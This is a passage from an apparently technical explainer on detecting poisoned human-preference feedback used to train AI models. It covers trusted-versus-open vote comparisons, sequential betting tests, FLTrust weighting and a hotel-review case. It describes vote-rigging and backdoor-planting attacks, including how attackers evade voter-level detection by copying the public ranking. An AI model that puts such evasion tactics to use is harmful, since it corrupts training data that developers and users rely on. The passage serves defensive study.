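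The first term falls as the open sample grows, but the second does not depend on N. In an example with 10,000 categories, an ε of 0.5 means that a quarter of the votes would have to change category to make the streams match. If the constant is left out, the test then needs 1,170 trusted votes with 1,170 open ones, 800 with 2,500, and 400 with 10,000. The requirement stays at 400 for larger open samples, even if the developer knows the open distribution exactly. These numbers show how the two samples trade off, but the constant could be large, so a developer can't use them to decide how many votes to collect.

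The floor is related to the birthday paradox, in which a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday. When the number of categories, c, is far larger than the number of trusted votes, most categories appear once or never, and a single appearance is weak evidence of how common a category is. The useful information comes from repeats, which begin to appear when the sample reaches about √c votes.

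Bhattacharya and Valiant's test compares the shares of common categories directly. For the other categories, it uses squared differences minus the amount expected by chance, like the sums of squares used earlier to search for narrow attacks. It also tests for equal preferences rather than equal changes. The lower bound on trusted comparisons would still apply to a test for equal changes, because even if the developer knew that the streams had matched perfectly in the earlier window, the later comparison would still be a closeness test.

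Confirming that two distributions are nearly equal takes a much larger sample than detecting that they differ. Bhattacharya and Valiant cite earlier results showing that, with c categories, the sample needed to measure the distance between two distributions grows in proportion to c/log c, compared with √c for detecting a difference. With 10,000 categories, c/log c is about 11 times √c.

Searching many slices also requires a much lower error rate than one in three. Repeating a test and taking the majority result multiplies the sample size by roughly log(1/δ), where δ is the permitted error rate. *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2020) gives a test for which the main term in the sample size grows only with the square root of that logarithm. Lowering the error rate from one in three to the 0.025% required by a Bonferroni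 correction for 200 slices would multiply that term by about 2.7, compared with 7.5 under majority voting.

### Several votes from one person

All the counts so far are of independent comparisons. If each rater votes many times, the usual adjustment is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of votes per rater, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike two votes by the same rater are. ρ is 0 if those votes are no more alike than votes by different raters, and 1 if they always agree. Dividing the number of votes by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent votes. With 50 raters casting 20 votes each and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the 1,000 votes are equivalent to about 513 independent ones.

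Asking the same 50 people for more votes soon stops helping, because their votes can never carry more information than 1,000 independent votes (50/0.05). To get the equivalent of 2,000, the developer could use 195 raters with 20 votes each, or 480 raters with five each. The second plan requires recruiting more people but takes only 2,400 votes instead of 3,900.

The right value of ρ is uncertain. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, nobody has measured it directly among people who supply feedback for language models. They suggest that raters who share an employer and working conditions may vote alike. In their example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

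One small study gives a rough idea of the correlation within a person's votes. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators each chose one story from each of 60 pairs of short stories written by different models. The estimated variation among the annotators corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the models compared. At a ρ of 0.1, the 1,000 votes above would be equivalent to about 345 independent votes.

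This adjustment made a large difference in the same study, where stories by GPT-5 won 60% of 140 votes against stories by GPT-4o. When the researchers resampled only the story pairs and kept the same seven annotators, GPT-5 was ahead in 99.9% of the resamples. When they also allowed for differences among annotators, the 95% interval for its win rate was 43% to 78%, which includes 50%.

Votes on the same pair of responses can also be correlated. The story study allowed for this when calculating that it could detect a difference of about 18 points between two win rates based on 140 votes each. If the votes were independent, the detectable difference would be 1.98/√140, or 16.7 points. Related prompts have a similar effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates a design effect of 3.4 for families of 25 similar prompts with a correlation of 0.1. It also notes that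 dividing the count by the design effect and using the result in an ordinary formula is only an approximation. When trusted raters judge stored open comparisons, the developer can avoid much of the problem by sending each pair to a single rater.

Ties reduce the count further if the win rate excludes them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on their personal information, 18% of usable judgments were ties. Detecting a 5-point shift takes 1,570 independent comparisons, or about 3,060 decisive votes from 153 people if each person casts 20 and ρ is 0.05. If 18% of judgments are ties, those people must make about 3,730 judgments per window.

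### A longer trusted baseline

The earlier trusted win rate contributes half the trusted noise, and the developer can reduce it by pooling several earlier windows. The test then compares the latest gap between the streams with their average gap in the earlier windows. With k earlier windows of n trusted comparisons each, the minimum detectable shift is

1.40 × √(1 + 1/k) / √n.

With 2,000 comparisons per window, using four earlier windows as the baseline instead of one lowers the smallest shift the test can reliably detect from 4.4 to 3.5 points. Alternatively, the developer could still detect a 4.4-point shift with only 1,250 comparisons per window. Adding more earlier windows could at most halve the original 2,000, because the latest window still needs enough comparisons of its own.

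The developer should calculate the gap within each window before averaging, so that drift common to both streams cancels. A longer baseline requires the gap to stay steady for longer. If the true gap varies by about 1 point from window to window, the detectable shift in this example rises from 3.5 to about 4.7 points. Collecting more votes per window does not reduce this extra noise.

### Asking the same people again

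If the same trusted raters judge the same pairs in both windows, unchanged answers cancel when the developer subtracts one win rate from the other, so only changed answers add noise. Let d be the share of answers that change between windows. When the overall shift is small, the variance of the trusted shift is about d/n, compared with 0.5/n for fresh raters and pairs. The required sample is therefore 2d times the size needed with fresh raters and pairs.

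In Keswani and colleagues' kidney-allocation experiment, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time on average. Two answers to the same question differ when exactly one is a departure. If departures are independent and have probability e, this happens with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 11% when e is 6% and 32% when e is 20%. The required sample falls to between 23% and 64% of the original, so a 5-point shift requires roughly 350 to 1,000 repeated comparisons instead of 1,570.

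Evidence from chatbot answers points to the less favourable end. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 of their earlier comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. A 32% rate of changed preferences would put the requirement at 64% of the original, though with so few comparisons, a requirement from about 43% to 85% is plausible. Participants chose the same response 74% of the time when they had originally called it "much better", against 59% for "slightly better". Repeating close comparisons therefore reduces the requirement the least.

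A rater who remembers the previous answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would make the test look more precise than it is and could hide real drift. The saving also applies only to old material and returning raters, so the developer still needs fresh comparisons.

### Using a model's predictions

An AI model can use little compute to predict which response people will prefer in every stored comparison. These predictions can correct for an unlucky sample of trusted comparisons, though they are not good enough to replace the trusted votes. Suppose the model predicts that short answers will win 54% of the comparisons that trusted raters received, but only 52% of all the stored comparisons they could have received. The trusted sample probably favours short answers slightly, so the developer should slightly lower the win rate for short answers calculated from the trusted votes.

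Statisticians call a prediction used in this way a control variate. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, apply it to win rates:

adjusted win rate = trusted win rate − α × (average prediction for the trusted sample − average prediction for all comparisons).

The best α is the covariance between votes and predictions divided by the variance of the predictions. With an α of 0.5, the adjustment in the example is 1 point. When the trusted sample is drawn at random from the stored comparisons, a model that consistently favours one side does not bias the result, because the same error appears in both averages.

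The adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ now means the correlation between the predictions and the human votes. On Chatbot Arena data, Zhou and colleagues found that four existing models would save 8% to 12% of the human votes. After further training on human preferences, one of them would save 24.8%. For a 5-point shift, a 12% saving would reduce the 1,570 trusted comparisons to about 1,380, and a 24.8% saving would reduce them to about 1,180.

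When a model's ratings correlate weakly with human ratings, collecting more of them does little to reduce the number of human ratings needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that if a study would need n* human ratings without a model, it needs at least n*(1 − R²) with one, where R² is the squared correlation between the two kinds of rating. If R² is 0.7, a study that would need 200 human ratings without the model needs 65 when the model rates 2,000 items, and at least 60 however many items it rates. If R² is 0.1, doubling the number of items the model rates saves almost no human ratings. The developer has to estimate R² from a pilot, and an estimate that is too high will leave the test underpowered.

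In the story study, the AI judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, but people preferred it only 55% of the time. A judge that nearly always gives the same answer can explain almost none of the variation in human votes, so using it as a predictor would barely reduce the number of trusted comparisons needed.

Prediction-powered inference applies the same idea to other estimates, such as Bradley-Terry scores. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) extend it to platforms that choose which models to compare based on earlier votes. They prove that reliable rankings still require some randomly chosen human comparisons unless the AI judge is perfect. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a related result showing that if a judge is only as accurate as the model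 it evaluates, correcting its bias can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

Sargent and colleagues also weight each human vote by the inverse of the probability that the platform would choose that comparison. A developer who oversamples medical or election questions needs the same kind of weighting to estimate the win rate of the whole stream.

Predictions and re-asking each reduce the number of trusted comparisons needed, but these reductions cannot simply be added together. A fixed model gives the same prediction for the same pair in both windows, so the two prediction adjustments cancel if every trusted comparison is a repeat.

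### Training the predictor on other data

The predictor must not learn from the open votes under test. If an attacker has poisoned those votes, the predictor may learn to predict the attacker's choices. Using its predictions in place of trusted votes would then mean comparing the open votes with predictions learned from them, and D would be near zero even during an attack.

The control-variate adjustment gives some protection, but only if the trusted comparisons are a random sample of the pool. Suppose an attack raises the open win rate by 5 points, entirely on prompts too private to show to trusted raters, and the developer wrongly leaves those prompts in the pool. The poisoned model's average prediction rises by 5 points for the pool but stays the same for the trusted sample. With an α of 0.5, the adjustment raises the trusted win rate by 2.5 points and halves D.

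Even with perfect random sampling, the standard error would be wrong. The formula for SE(D) adds the variances of the open and trusted win rates, which is valid when their chance errors are independent. The errors may be correlated if the same open votes determine both the open win rate and the predictions used to adjust the trusted one. Sargent and colleagues face a similar difficulty when a platform uses its pool of unrated prompts both to choose comparisons and to improve estimates. They have to analyse the two sources of error jointly, even though their AI judge was trained on outside data.

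The safest training data for the predictor is feedback collected before both windows or taken from a separate dataset. Similarly, for each model they evaluated, Zhou and colleagues trained the predictor only on comparisons that did not involve that model, and it still transferred well enough to produce the 24.8% saving. A developer can also train the predictor on trusted votes, as long as it never predicts a vote it was trained on. In either case, the developer should fix the predictor before looking at the later window and use the same version for both windows, because an update between them could change how much noise the predictor removes and make the two estimates harder to compare.

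## Repeating the test and acting on an alarm

A developer who collects feedback continuously will want to run the test every week or month. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in a year with no attacks is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%.

Weekly tests are rarely independent. If they all use the same earlier window, they share its chance errors, so one unlucky trusted sample can set off alarms for weeks. This dependence makes at least one false alarm in a year less likely than it would be with independent tests, but the false alarms come in runs, which are easy to mistake for confirmation.

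The Bonferroni correction used for slices also works for weekly tests. Dividing the 5% significance level by 52 for a year of tests raises the required z from 1.96 to about 3.30, so the developer needs about 2.2 times as many trusted comparisons to detect the same shift. The developer also has to decide in advance how many tests to run.

Adding votes to an undecided test and running it again causes the same problem. Someone who checks after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 5% has a false alarm rate of about 19%. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2021) cites a survey in which more than 55% of psychologists admitted to this practice.

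### Testing by betting

Some tests keep their false alarm rate however often the developer checks the results. Duan, Ramdas and Wasserman (2022) explain the principle for randomised experiments in *Interactive rank testing by betting*. An analyst bets toy money on which subjects received a treatment and learns the answer after each bet. If the treatment does nothing, the outcomes give no clue about who received it, so the bets are fair and the analyst has no reliable way to win a large amount. Large winnings are therefore evidence of an effect.

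To apply this to feedback, the developer draws stored open comparisons at random and has a trusted rater judge each one without seeing the open vote. The developer discards pairs of votes that agree. In each remaining pair, either the open voter chose the short answer and the trusted rater chose the long one, or the reverse. These two kinds of disagreement are equally likely if short answers have the same win rate in both streams. False votes for short answers make the first kind more common.

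The developer starts with one toy dollar and stakes 20% of the current total on the first direction at every disagreement. A correct bet multiplies the money by 1.2 and a wrong one by 0.8. After n disagreements, k of them in the predicted direction, the developer has

1.2^k × 0.8^(n − k) dollars.

The developer raises an alarm if the total ever reaches $20. When the null chance is 50%, the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, even if the betting never stops. This is because players of a fair game end with $1 on average, and if more than 5% of them could reach $20 and stop, the average would be higher than $1. Ville's inequality generalizes this to any false alarm rate α, with a threshold of 1/α.

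Suppose the true chance of the predicted direction is 60%. The logarithm of the money then grows by an average of 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or 0.0201, per disagreement. Reaching $20 takes

ln 20 / 0.0201 ≈ 149 disagreements on average,

ignoring the small amount by which the last bet overshoots. A stake of 20% is the best choice here. Turner and colleagues point out that the bet with the fastest average growth in the logarithm also minimises the expected amount of data needed for an alarm.

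The number of disagreements varies widely around the average, with a standard deviation of about 120. The developer would need roughly 220 to have an 80% chance of an alarm, whereas a conventional one-sided test with a sample size fixed in advance would need about 152. In return for the larger number, the developer can stop early when the evidence is strong and continue when it is weak. Duan and colleagues note that an analyst who has not yet rejected the null hypothesis can add new subjects without correction.

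A 60% chance represents a fairly large attack. If honest open voters and trusted raters disagree on 40% of comparisons, and both are evenly divided overall, it corresponds to a poisoned fraction of about 17%. A poisoned fraction of 10% would produce a chance of only 56%, and even with the best stake for that case, the developer would need about 400 disagreements, or about 980 comparisons judged twice. That is fewer than the 1,570 trusted comparisons per window given earlier for the same 5-point shift, but only because this bet looks for a shift in one direction and treats the baseline gap as known.

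### Choosing the stakes

Staking too much on each disagreement can hide an attack. If the true chance of winning is 55% and the developer keeps staking 20%, the money does not grow on average. With a stake of 10%, it would reach $20 after about 600 disagreements. The developer doesn't know the size of an attack in advance, but can adjust the stake based on the disagreements seen so far, as long as they set it before seeing the next one. Turner and colleagues learn the likely win rates from earlier data in this way.

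A developer can also split the dollar among several bets and add up the results. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the rule behind this: the average of two **e-values** is also an e-value, and so is the product of independent ones. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis, like the money in a fair game. A developer worried about attacks in either direction can put 50 cents on each. The winning half must then grow 40-fold, which takes about 183 disagreements instead of 149.

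Splitting the starting dollar also helps when an attack starts late. After 200 disagreements without an attack, constant bets of 20% of the balance typically leave less than two cents, and an attack that begins then takes about 350 more disagreements to detect. If the developer instead divides the dollar into twelve equal parts and starts betting with one each month, a new part has to grow 240-fold to raise an alarm, which takes about 270 disagreements. The chance of a false alarm over the whole year is still at most 5%. The developer can start again with a new dollar the following year, but the 5% limit then applies to each year separately.

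Instead of using disagreements on the same comparison, the developer can compare blocks of votes from the two streams, such as 50 open votes and one trusted vote, as Turner and colleagues do. Each block multiplies the money by the probability of seeing those votes if the streams differ as suspected, divided by their probability if the streams share one win rate. Larger blocks make better use of an abundant open stream, though the developer must fix each block's size before its first vote. For developers who test by slice, *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data* (2023) extends the method to data divided into subgroups.

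Turner and colleagues applied their test to a clinical trial that researchers had stopped early because of harm. The researchers had used a p-value designed for a fixed sampling plan, which they had not followed, so the strength of their evidence was hard to judge. The betting test would have justified stopping after the same number of events.

### When the bets are not fair

The 5% guarantee depends on knowing the baseline gap. If honest open voters favour short answers by 2 points more than trusted raters do, and the streams disagree on 40% of comparisons, then 52.5% of honest disagreements go in the predicted direction. A developer who assumes 50% instead, and adjusts the stakes to the data, will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually, typically after about 2,400 disagreements.

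If the gap is known, the developer can change the payout so that the bet is fair at 52.5%. Detecting a true chance of 60% then takes about 263 disagreements. More often, the developer has only an estimate of the gap. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (Turner and Grünwald, 2022) extends the test to null hypotheses in which the two rates differ by a fixed amount, or by at most that amount, in percentage points or log-odds. A developer who can say only that the honest gap is at most 4 points can bet against that limit. In the same example, the null chance becomes 55% and the test takes about 588 disagreements. If the limit comes from a confidence interval, the chance that the interval is wrong adds to the false alarm rate.

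The gap must also stay the same while the betting continues, which is the equal-drift assumption again. The trusted rater should judge each comparison soon after the open voter does, before tastes change.

The bets also require independent votes. If one person casts many of the sampled open votes, early disagreements predict that person's later votes, and the money can grow without an attack. Taking at most one comparison from each open voter avoids this, but it changes the win rate if heavy users have different tastes, so the baseline gap should come from a sample drawn the same way.

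### Window length and slow attacks

The four-win-rate test still needs a window, and the best length depends on how long an attack lasts. Suppose the developer collects 500 trusted comparisons a week and has plenty of open votes. An attack that raises the open win rate by 10 points for a single week has an 88% chance of setting off a test with one-week windows. With four-week windows, the average rise is only 2.5 points, and the chance falls to 35%. Longer windows are better for a steady attack of 5 points, which has a 35% chance of setting off the test in any one-week window and an 88% chance in a four-week window.

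A window should cover whole weeks if people use the assistant differently at weekends. It should also end before each training run, since an alarm that arrives afterwards can't keep the false votes out of the model.

An attacker who adds false votes slowly can often evade a test that compares each window only with the previous one. Suppose false votes raise the open win rate by half a percentage point each month. With 2,000 trusted comparisons per window, each monthly test has about a 6% chance of raising an alarm, barely above the 5% chance with no attack. After a year, the open win rate is 6 points too high, which a test against the original window would detect about 96% of the time.

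Keeping the original window forever can eventually cause a false alarm, because honest preferences in the two streams may also move apart by a fraction of a point each month, which can add up over a year. The developer can sensibly run two comparisons, one with the previous window and one with a fixed window from a period it has good reason to trust, each with a 2.5% false alarm rate. If only the fixed-window comparison raises an alarm, the developer should look for either a slow attack or slow honest divergence. Drawing a new random panel of trusted raters from the open users can help to distinguish the two, because the original panel may have become unrepresentative.

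### How often an alarm is right

Even with a 5% false alarm rate, most alarms can be false if attacks are rare. Suppose attackers affect 1% of windows and the test has 80% power. Out of 10,000 windows, 100 contain an attack, and 80 of those raise an alarm. Another 495 alarms come from the 9,900 windows without an attack, at the 5% false alarm rate. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14%, are right.

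If the developer repeats the test on independent data after each alarm, 64 of the 80 attacks and about 25 of the 495 quiet windows trigger a second alarm. About 72% of these second alarms correspond to real attacks.

| Share of windows with an attack | Chance of an attack after one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 20% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% |

The first column is the hardest to fill in. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that Chatbot Arena's operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate their ranking, but careful attacks may leave no record. A developer should try several plausible values and see whether the decision changes.

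The second test must use new votes for both windows. If the developer collects new votes only for the later window, the same chance error in the earlier one affects both tests. When the windows are the same size, a false alarm repeats about 18% of the time instead of 5%, and only about 43% of repeated alarms are correct. The developer should therefore reserve some of the earlier window's votes for the second test from the start, as in the search for slices.

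A $20 total in the betting test should be read with the same caution. With constant stakes of 20%, it means that the disagreements are 20 times as likely under a true chance of 60% as under 50%. If only one window in a hundred contains such an attack, the odds are still about 5 to 1 against one. Making the odds even takes a total of $99, which requires about 228 disagreements on average. The developer can keep betting until the total is high enough for the decision at hand.

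Repeating the test guards only against false alarms caused by chance. Suppose that honest tastes differ between the trusted and open groups in another 5% of windows, by enough to raise an alarm 80% of the time. Then only about 8% of first alarms come from attacks. Among windows that raise a second alarm, the share is still only 16%, because an honest difference is as likely as an attack to raise the alarm again. To tell the two apart, the developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as which accounts cast the votes.

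### Choosing a response

The developer can keep training on the feedback, hold back the affected slice, collect more trusted data or return to an earlier version of the model. Each option can do harm in a different case.

| Response | If the change was genuine | If it was an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keep training | No cost | The model learns what the attacker wanted |
| Hold the slice back | The model goes on serving old tastes on that topic | Little cost, if the slice contains all the false votes |
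| Collect more trusted data | The developer pays for extra votes | The developer pays for extra votes, and the model keeps learning from false ones unless the slice is on hold |
| Roll back | Users lose all the improvements made since the earlier version | Little harm remains, if the earlier version predates the attack |

Suppose that training on a poisoned slice would do ten times as much harm as leaving out an honest one for a month. Holding a slice back is then worthwhile when the chance of an attack exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A single alarm in the example above puts the chance at 14%, which would justify a hold even though the alarm is probably false. If a needless rollback does as much harm as a necessary one prevents, the developer should roll back only when the chance exceeds 50%, which would take two independent alarms.

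These ratios differ between topics. Weak evidence may justify a hold for advice about drug doses, whereas a poisoned preference for bullet points can wait for another batch of trusted votes. For the same reason, the false alarm rate need not be 5% for every topic. Lowering it to 0.5% would raise the share of first alarms that are correct from 14% to 62%, but would require about 1.7 times as many trusted comparisons.

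A hold should be reversible. The developer can store the votes and train on them later if the trusted stream catches up with the open one. But an automatic hold lets an attacker block a genuine change by casting enough false votes to set off an alarm. A time limit on each hold reduces the damage, because the developer must either collect more trusted data or make a decision when it expires.

Rolling back a model requires a record of which votes went into each version. Without it, a developer who discovers a slow attack won't know how far back to go. If the record exists and only a small share of the votes is affected, retraining without those votes may be better than rolling back and losing months of unrelated improvements.

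### Looking for the voters responsible

An alarm doesn't show who cast the false votes. The researchers who studied attacks on Chatbot Arena also proposed a test for individual voters. Its null hypothesis is that a person's votes follow the known pattern of honest users. The defender estimates that pattern from past votes, multiplies the probabilities of the person's choices to get a likelihood L, and calculates

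T = −2 ln L.

Unusual choices make T large. The defender simulates many honest voters, each with the same number of votes as the real voter. The p-value is the share of simulated voters whose T is at least as large as the real voter's, and the defender flags any voter with a p-value below 1%.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that honest users prefer the stronger model 80% of the time and the test flags anyone with a p-value below 1%. A voter who splits ten votes evenly between stronger and weaker models has a p-value of 3.3% and isn't flagged, but with twenty votes split evenly the p-value drops to about 0.3%. An attacker can therefore avoid detection by casting only a few votes from each account. The test will also flag up to 1% of honest voters, which could mean 1,000 people on a site with 100,000.

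In simulations with Chatbot Arena data, the test identified attackers who always voted for their favoured model and chose at random when it was absent. It failed against attackers who used the public ranking to vote like everyone else whenever their model was absent, because an attacker who agrees with the majority in nearly every comparison has a low T.

To counter this, the researchers added random noise to the published Bradley-Terry scores, so that an attacker who copied the ranking would copy its errors too. The defender, who knows both sets of scores, can compare how likely a person's votes are under the noisy ranking and under the true one. More noise made attackers easier to detect but gave honest readers a less accurate ranking. A developer who collects feedback privately can't use this defence, because there is no published ranking to alter. Attackers then have to guess what honest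 users prefer, though this is not difficult for many prompts.

Requiring a login, limiting the votes per account and refusing repeated prompts all make an attack more expensive. The team estimated that without defences, an attack would cost only about $440, mostly for software to recognise the favoured model's answers. If every prompt had to be new, each would cost about $2.20. In one simulation, moving a model from fifth place to first took 206,000 prompts, because the model appeared in so few comparisons. At $2.20 per prompt, that attack would cost about $450,000.

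However, an attacker can also raise a model's rank by voting in comparisons that don't include it. Bradley-Terry scores are linked, so a vote between any two models can affect the rank of a third. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, where they simulated attacks on a record of about 1.7 million real votes. With 20,000 false votes, attackers who voted strategically in every comparison raised the favoured model by about ten places, while those who acted only when it appeared raised it by about four.

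At first, the individual test caught one of the two attack strategies. When the attacker cast about 20% of the votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, but the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. The other strategy was hard to detect even without this disguise.

Min and colleagues then tried filtering individual votes instead of users, since an attacker may have many accounts. The filter discarded any vote for the weaker of two models if past votes put the stronger model's chance of winning above a set threshold. Even with the threshold at 70%, the strategic attacks raised the target model by six or seven places.

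Such a filter doesn't suit a developer who wants to follow changing tastes. Suppose one kind of answer has always won 75% of comparisons. At a threshold of 70%, the filter removes every vote for the other kind, including those from honest users, and the filtered win rate becomes 100%. If tastes then shift so that the first kind would win only 60%, the filter will remove all evidence of the change. The test for individuals has a milder form of this problem, because honest people whose tastes have changed look unusual compared with old votes. A developer can reduce this problem by estimating the honest pattern from recent trusted votes.

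Differential shift testing complements these methods because it pools votes from all accounts. An attacker who spreads 1,000 false votes over 1,000 accounts can defeat a test of individual accounts, but this leaves D unchanged. After an alarm, the developer can group the open votes by account age, network or payment method and calculate D for each group. As with slices, the groups should not depend on how people voted. If the developer suspects particular accounts because of their votes, it can check them fairly by testing whether their later votes also diverge from trusted judgements of the same comparisons.

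### Weighting by trusted data instead of waiting for an alarm

Some systems use trusted data continuously to decide how much influence each contributor has. The best-known example comes from federated learning, in which phones or other devices train a shared model on their own data and send a server only the resulting changes to the model. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) gives the server its own small clean dataset, often just 100 examples. In each round, the server trains on this dataset and compares its own update with each device's.

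The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they conflict:

trust score = max(0, cosine similarity with the server's update).

The server rescales every update to the same size as its own, so that nobody can dominate the average by sending a huge one. It then averages the updates, weighting each by its trust score and giving no weight to any that conflict with the server's update.

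In tests on handwritten digits, the resulting model misread 5% to 6% of the digits when a fifth of the devices were malicious, about the same as without an attack. A model trained only on the 100 clean examples misread 21%. Using a small trusted sample to filter a large open one therefore worked much better than training on the trusted sample alone.

The method depends on the trusted data resembling everyone else's. Cao and colleagues made their trusted dataset less representative by drawing more of it from a single digit. When that digit made up 40% of the examples, the error rate stayed at or below 8%. When it made up 80%, the error rate was 11% without an attack but 90% under an attack designed to defeat the method. When all the examples were of that digit, the error rate was 80% even without an attack.

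Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, report that FLTrust often treats honest devices as outliers when their data differ greatly from the server's. They propose comparing each device's update with its own previous one, which kept models more accurate in their experiments. But this method penalises any abrupt change. In one test, it reduced its trust in attackers to zero when they began to send honest updates. It might well do the same to honest people who had changed their minds.

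A more recent test, from October 2026, applied the weighting with suitable trusted data. In *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026), ten simulated devices fine-tuned a model that recognises sketches. The malicious devices tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model label any sketch with a certain mark as a doughnut. The server had 1,000 trusted images from the original model's training data.

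| Malicious devices | Backdoor success with ordinary averaging | With FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 of 10 | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 of 10 | 54.7% | 50.2% |

FLTrust never excluded a device completely. Most of each attacker's data was clean, so the malicious updates still pointed partly in the right direction and received lower but positive scores. With five malicious devices, the backdoor's success rate was still rising when training ended, from 3.0% after 40 rounds to 4.0% after 50. Perifanis and Pavlidis conclude that the defence slows the backdoor substantially without eliminating it.

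Applied to preference feedback, this kind of weighting would limit damage starting with the first false vote, without requiring a window or a threshold. It would also rely more heavily on the trusted stream, because the baseline gap cancels out of D but not out of a trust score. Honest users who have always disagreed with the trusted raters would therefore permanently lose influence. One or two votes from a user would also be too few for a reliable score. The experiments described here all classified images or sensor and network data, so it is unknown how well the method would work on human preferences.

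A developer who adopts such weights should still calculate D from the unweighted votes. The weights pull the open stream towards the trusted one, so a D calculated after weighting could stay near zero during an attack.

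## Two comparisons from practice: hotel reviews and a ChatGPT update

In two real cases, open feedback differed from feedback from a more trusted source. Economists used one such difference to look for fake hotel reviews. At OpenAI, ordinary users and expert testers disagreed about a new version of ChatGPT, although no attack was involved.

### An open review site and a verified one

*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared two travel websites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor. Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked at least one night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months. Faking a review on Expedia therefore meant booking a room and leaving a credit card record. TripAdvisor corresponds to the open stream and Expedia to the trusted one.

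In October 2011, the researchers collected reviews of 2,931 hotels that appeared on both sites, all in the 25th to 75th largest US cities. The ratings and percentages below are averages across hotels.

| | TripAdvisor | Expedia |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | 350,485 | 123,569 |
| Star rating | 3.52 | 3.95 |
| One- and two-star reviews | 25% | 15% |
| Five-star reviews | 31% | 44% |

The difference of 0.43 stars is a baseline gap and doesn't show that anyone cheated, because people who visit a review site to describe a stay may be harder to please than people who review a hotel on the site where they booked it. A small gap wouldn't have shown that the reviews were honest either, since fake praise and fake criticism can cancel out in an average.

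### Comparing hotels by their motive to cheat

The researchers compared hotels with stronger and weaker motives to cheat, because they had no earlier period without cheating to use as a baseline. They argued that a fake review helps only one hotel, while the penalty for getting caught can affect every hotel in the same company. After an executive at an Irish hotel solicited positive reviews, for example, TripAdvisor posted a warning about that hotel and removed reviews of others in its group. An independent hotel with a small owner therefore has less to lose than a chain hotel whose owner has many properties. A hotel also has more reason to criticise a competitor next door than one across town.

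For each hotel, the researchers subtracted the share of five-star reviews on Expedia from the share on TripAdvisor. They then compared this gap between the two kinds of hotel:

(TripAdvisor − Expedia, strong motive) − (TripAdvisor − Expedia, weak motive).

The calculation has the same form as D, but it compares stronger and weaker motives instead of earlier and later windows. For one- and two-star reviews, the relevant motives were those of other hotels within half a kilometre. The researchers also adjusted for characteristics such as a hotel's age, class and type of location.

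The gap in five-star reviews was 2.4 percentage points higher for independent hotels than for chain hotels, and 3.1 points lower for hotels whose owner had several properties. Together, these make the gap 5.5 points higher for an independent hotel with a small owner than for a chain hotel with a large one. For an average hotel with 120 TripAdvisor reviews, that is about 7 extra five-star reviews.

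Bad reviews showed the same pattern. Having a neighbour with a small owner raised the gap in one- and two-star reviews by 3.0 points, and by another 1.7 if the neighbour was independent. That amounts to about 6 more bad reviews out of 120 than an isolated hotel would have.

Mayzlin and colleagues interpret the extra reviews as fakes, but they did not try to identify individual fakes. They also could not measure faking that was equally common at all hotels, because it would have cancelled out in the comparison.

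### TripAdvisor's reply

The estimates assume that TripAdvisor and Expedia users place the same value on a hotel's ownership and chain membership, and on those of neighbouring hotels. This corresponds to the assumption of equal drift. TripAdvisor in effect challenged it in 2012, when it responded to the researchers' working paper. Kevin Carter, a company spokesman, told the travel news site PhocusWire that TripAdvisor's travellers appreciated the personal service and value of some smaller properties. He also said that the company used automated screening and a team of investigators to deal with suspicious reviews.

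If TripAdvisor's users like small independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, those hotels would get extra five-star reviews there without cheating. Mayzlin and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out. When they adjusted for the hotel characteristics they could measure, the estimated effects of independence and ownership on five-star reviews fell by roughly half, so unmeasured characteristics might explain some of the rest. When they also allowed the two sites' users to have different tastes for each of the ten largest hotel brands, the effect of independence fell to 0.8 points and was no longer statistically significant. The effect of ownership fell to 1.9 points but remained significant.

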